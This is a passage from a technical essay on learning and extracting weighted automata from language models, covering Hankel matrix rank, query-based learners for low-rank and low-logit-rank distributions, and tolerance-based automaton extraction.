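|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1/2 | 0.625 | 0.219 | 0.086 |
| a | 2/3 | 0.583 | 0.229 | 0.099 |
| aa | 4/5 | 0.550 | 0.238 | 0.109 |
| aaa | 8/9 | 0.528 | 0.243 | 0.116 |

No two rows are equal, so a machine with one state per distinct row would need infinitely many states. But every row is a mixture of the same two rows, one for each mode. The rank is therefore 2, and a weighted automaton with two states computes f exactly.

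*Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that the rank of any finite part of the matrix is a lower bound on the size of the automaton. As with distinct rows, a finite part gives no upper bound.

### Small deviations

Small errors can raise a table's exact rank as easily as its number of distinct rows. A table for the even-a's language with 1,000 prefixes and 1,000 suffixes, half of each with an even number of a's, has two distinct rows and rank 2. Adding an independent random error of about 0.001 to every entry makes all 1,000 rows different and almost certainly raises the rank to 1,000.

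The table's singular values, which measure how much of it lies along each independent direction, hardly change. Two are still about 500, and none of the other 998 is much above 0.06. Dropping the small ones gives a rank-2 table very close to the original. Approximate rank counts only the directions that matter at a chosen accuracy, whereas Myhill–Nerode classes have no accuracy setting. *Singular Value Automata and Approximate Minimization* (2017) uses the same idea to shrink a weighted automaton.

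Low-rank approximation has two limitations. First, two entries of a Hankel matrix must be equal whenever their prefixes and suffixes form the same string. Reducing the rank usually breaks this pattern, so the result may not correspond to any automaton. *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling* (2021) avoids this problem for one-letter alphabets, where a theory of optimal approximation exists. Second, a single misclassified string adds singular values of only about 1 to the table above, so a low-rank approximation removes the error along with the noise. This is useful for recovering T but not for describing N.

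### Learning any low-rank distribution

Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, consider models that produce strings of a fixed length T. Such a model has rank S if, for every prefix length, the matrix of probabilities of futures given prefixes has rank at most S. This definition covers every hidden Markov model with S hidden states, which moves at random between unobserved states and emits a symbol at each step. The two-mode source is a simple example, except that its strings vary in length.

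Liu and Moitra's learner makes conditional queries, in which it gives the model a prefix and receives one random continuation. Kakade, Krishnamurthy, Mahajan and Zhang introduced these queries, partly in the hope of generalising L*, but their algorithm worked only for distributions with an extra property called high fidelity. Liu and Moitra removed that condition.

The learner represents the model by a few prefixes of each length whose rows span all the others. The choice of prefixes affects how much estimation errors grow. In the two-mode example, the rows of ε and a span all the others, but the row of aaa is 7/3 times the row of a minus 4/3 times the row of ε, so errors of 0.01 in the two estimates could add up to almost 0.04. If the learner keeps ε and aaa instead, the row of a is 4/7 times the row of ε plus 3/7 times the row of aaa, and errors don't grow. A set of rows that expresses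 all the others with coefficients between −1 and 1 is called a barycentric spanner, and one always exists.

To generate a string, the learner tracks how the current row combines the spanning rows, which gives the probabilities of the next symbol. After drawing a symbol, it rewrites the combination in terms of the spanning rows for the next length. Small errors could grow exponentially over many steps, so after each step the learner replaces the combination with the nearest allowed one. It uses relative entropy to define "nearest" because projecting in this measure does not push the estimate further from the truth.

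Liu and Moitra prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, the learned distribution is within η of the model in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of strings. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in S, T, the alphabet size and 1/η. After learning, the learner can generate any number of strings without further queries.

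The theorem needs no equivalence queries, because the learner can find the continuations that matter by sampling from the model, and the guarantee weights errors by how often the model produces them. But this weighting also allows large errors after rare prefixes. If the model begins only one string in 200 with x, a learner could get everything after x wrong and still be within 0.005 of the model in total variation distance. Applying a per-token cutoff of 0.001 to the original and learned models could then give very different languages.

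### Real models and logit rank

Real language models do not have low rank in this sense. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) explains that two ordinary prefixes of text have almost no likely continuations in common. Their rows are nearly disjoint, so no row can be a weighted sum of the others, and a sample of n prefixes gives a rank of about n.

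They therefore work with logits. The logit of a token is its log probability minus the average log probability over all tokens. A logit matrix has a row for each history h and a column for each pair of a future f and a token z. Each entry is the logit of z after the model has read h followed by f. A model has logit rank d if every such matrix has rank at most d.

Taking logarithms can greatly reduce the rank. Consider a model that writes 40 random bits and then repeats them. After the first half, each of the 2⁴⁰ possible histories has a different continuation, so the rank in probabilities is about 1.1 trillion. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, show that a model with a state of 41 numbers can approximate this distribution arbitrarily closely. Forty of the numbers store the bits, and each later logit depends only on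 one of them and a constant.

The same paper reports the measurements that motivate the theory. The experiments covered OLMo, Llama and Gemma models and Mamba, which is not a transformer, with up to about 10,000 histories and as many futures from sources such as Wikipedia. The i-th singular value of the logit matrix fell roughly as i^(−α), with α slightly above ½ in most cases. When α is above ½, a fixed rank is enough to achieve a given relative accuracy however large the matrix becomes, whereas below ½ the required rank grows with the matrix. An untrained OLMo model had α = 0.374, so training creates the structure. But the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model had α = 0.536, which is only narrowly above ½ and so a weak basis for extrapolating to all possible histories.

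A further experiment suggests that the structure can be used to generate text. Golowich and colleagues wrote the row of a target prompt as a weighted sum of the rows of scrambled, meaningless prompts. They then generated a continuation of the target by querying the model only on the meaningless prompts and combining the logits. The result was closer to the model's real behaviour than their baselines, which included an earlier training checkpoint. However, finding the weights required queries on the target prompt.

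### Why samples alone fail

Learning from random samples can be hard even when the logit rank is only 2. In the noisy parity problem, a model outputs n random bits and then one more, which is the parity of the bits at certain secret positions, flipped with a fixed probability such as 10%. A history affects later bits only through the parity of its secret bits so far. The logit matrix for histories of any one length therefore has at most two distinct rows, so its rank is at most 2. Yet cryptographers assume that finding the secret positions from random samples is intractable.

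With queries, a learner can easily find the secret positions. It queries the probabilities of the last bit after n zeros, then after each n-bit string with a single 1. If the 1 is in a secret position, the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 swap. For n = 100, this takes 101 queries.

### The guarantee for logit queries

The learner of Golowich and colleagues may ask for all next-token logits after any prefix. Its algorithm resembles L*, with dimensions in place of states:

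1. It keeps a set of test futures for each position and chooses spanning histories, using only the logits on those futures.
2. It runs its current sampler alongside fresh strings from the model and compares the logits on further futures.
3. If they disagree, it adds the offending future to the tests and starts again.

A disagreement reveals a new direction in a d-dimensional space, much as a counterexample in L* reveals a new state. A new direction can appear only about d times per position, up to logarithmic factors. To stop errors from compounding, the sampler solves a linear program at every token to recompute the coefficients for all earlier steps and keep them small.

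If the model's logit rank is exactly d, the algorithm gets within any chosen total variation distance in time polynomial in d, T, the vocabulary size and the inverse of that distance. The theorem also allows some misfit, meaning the average difference between the model's logits and those of the best rank-d matrices. The average is over histories and futures from the model itself, apart from a random last token in each. An average is enough because every query joins the beginning of one sampled string to a later stretch of another, with at most a token changed at the join. The learner therefore never has to rely on the model's answers to very strange strings, a common source of trouble when a network serves as a teacher. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guaranteed distance is

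(T³¹ · d^9.5 · |Σ|⁴ · misfit)^(1/9).

The theorem allows very little misfit. For strings of ten bits, logit rank 10 and a distance of 0.1, the misfit must be below about 2 × 10⁻⁵¹. The bound on queries is about 10²², although there are only 1,023 prefixes to query. The theorem shows that the number of queries grows polynomially, but its bound is useless for planning how many to make.

More seriously, real models don't meet its condition. Golowich and colleagues say the misfit must fall faster than d^(−9.5) as the rank d rises, while in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model it falls only as about d^(−0.1). At that rate, halving the misfit takes about a thousand times the rank. They describe their result as the first end-to-end guarantee for distributions that plausibly capture modern language models. That seems fair for the kind of structure they assume, but not for the amount. They don't know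 whether the required misfit has to depend on d at all, so a better theorem may close much of the gap.

The learner also needs the logits. If an interface returns only sampled tokens, the learner can estimate the logits by repeating a query, but a token with probability one in a million takes millions of samples to measure. Raising the temperature setting, where the interface allows it, evens out the probabilities and makes rare tokens easier to measure. It is an open problem whether samples after chosen prefixes are enough in general.

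### A predictor instead of a diagram

These algorithms return a procedure for generating strings. Golowich and colleagues prove that low logit rank is equivalent to having a linear state model. Such a model keeps a vector of d numbers and, at each token, multiplies it by a matrix that depends on the token and may also depend on the position. Another matrix maps the vector to the next logits. However, the sampler that their later algorithm returns need not be a linear state model of rank d.

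A simplified version of that algorithm, run at rank 4,000 on a small model trained on children's stories, produced readable sentences about a baby bear. A linear state model of that size would have at least one update matrix per token, each with 16 million numbers, so it would be too large for anyone to draw or read a rule from.

Even a small weighted automaton, combined with a cutoff, may have no equivalent DFA of any size. For example, a weighted automaton with two states can compute the number of a's in a string minus the number of b's, because it needs to store only that difference and the constant 1. If we accept a string when the result is positive, we get the language of strings with more a's than b's, which no DFA recognizes.

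### From transformers to weighted automata

In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) aim to convert a decoder-only transformer, the type behind most language models, into a weighted automaton. Their theorem covers a transformer with one layer and one attention head, without positional encodings or the feed-forward part that normally follows attention.

The first step rewrites attention as a recurrent network. Attention computes a weighted average over all tokens so far, which can be updated one token at a time by keeping a running total of the weights. But the weights depend on a query vector that comes from the last token, so they all change whenever a new token arrives. The construction fixes the final query in advance, which gives a different recurrent network for each possible last token. One could run a copy for every token in the vocabulary,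 but this fails in a transformer with several layers, where the query depends on the whole prefix. The paper's formula also mistakenly divides by the total weight twice, which is easy to correct.

The second step fills a Hankel matrix with the network's outputs for all prefixes and suffixes of up to θ tokens, keeps the r largest singular values, and constructs a weighted automaton with r states. If the matrix has rank r, the automaton is exact on strings of up to θ tokens. The paper does not show that r is small, and the disjoint continuations of real language models suggest that it would not be. If the rank is greater than r, the proof sketch bounds the error by a polynomial factor times the error of the low-rank approximation. This factor does not depend on the singular values that the algorithm keeps. But the algorithm divides by those values, so a very small one could make the error much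 larger.

The matrix has about |Σ|^(2θ) entries. With two symbols and θ = 10, that is about 4 million. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, it is more than 6 × 10¹⁸. Agarwal and colleagues say the matrix's size kept them from trying the method on a real transformer.

They also propose a statistical test that could replace an equivalence query. It checks whether a model's output distribution is within a distance ε of a known weighted automaton's. The number of samples it needs again grows exponentially with θ. As stated, the test must accept every distance just below ε and reject every distance just above it, which no finite sample can do reliably. A workable version would need separate thresholds for accepting and rejecting, with a gap between them.

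### Similar prefixes do not form classes

To get a machine that a person can read, one can return to separate states and give each its own next-token probabilities, which produces a probabilistic deterministic automaton. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, adapt L* to extract one from a language model. They treat two rows as matching if no entry differs by more than a tolerance t, because a network may return slightly different probabilities after every prefix, and requiring equal rows could then create a new state each time.

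Matching within a tolerance is not an equivalence relation, because it is not transitive. In the two-mode example, the source stops with probability 0.625 after ε, 0.583 after a and 0.515 after aaaa. With t = 0.1, ε matches a and a matches aaaa, but ε does not match aaaa.

The Myhill–Nerode construction relies on transitivity. Without it, the prefix a could share a state with either ε or aaaa, so there is no unique minimal machine. If the learner merges all prefixes connected by a chain of matches, prefixes with very different probabilities can end up in one state. Transitions may also not be well defined, because two prefixes in the same state may lead, on the same symbol, to prefixes that match each other but that the learner has placed in different states.

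Weiss and colleagues deal with this by forming rough groups and splitting any group whose members lead to different groups on the same symbol. They then split the groups further until all members of each group match one another, and finally repeat the first kind of split, because the second may have undone it. The resulting automaton is deterministic and respects the tolerance, but it can have more states than necessary. In the example, ε and aaaa must go into different states once both are in the table, even though a single state that always stops with probability 0.5625 would be within 0.0625 of the source after every prefix.

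If an automaton only has to be within t of the network everywhere, the network's answers for two prefixes that share a state can differ by up to 2t. Only a difference of more than 2t proves that the prefixes need different states.

Rounding the probabilities to fixed intervals would restore transitivity, since two prefixes either fall into the same intervals or don't. But Weiss and colleagues note that this can be too strict near the interval boundaries. A boundary at 0.5, for example, separates 0.499 from 0.501.

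Small errors at each step can also compound into a large error over a whole string. The one-state machine gives a run of 20 a's only about a seventh of its true probability, because it slightly underestimates the chance of continuing at almost every step.
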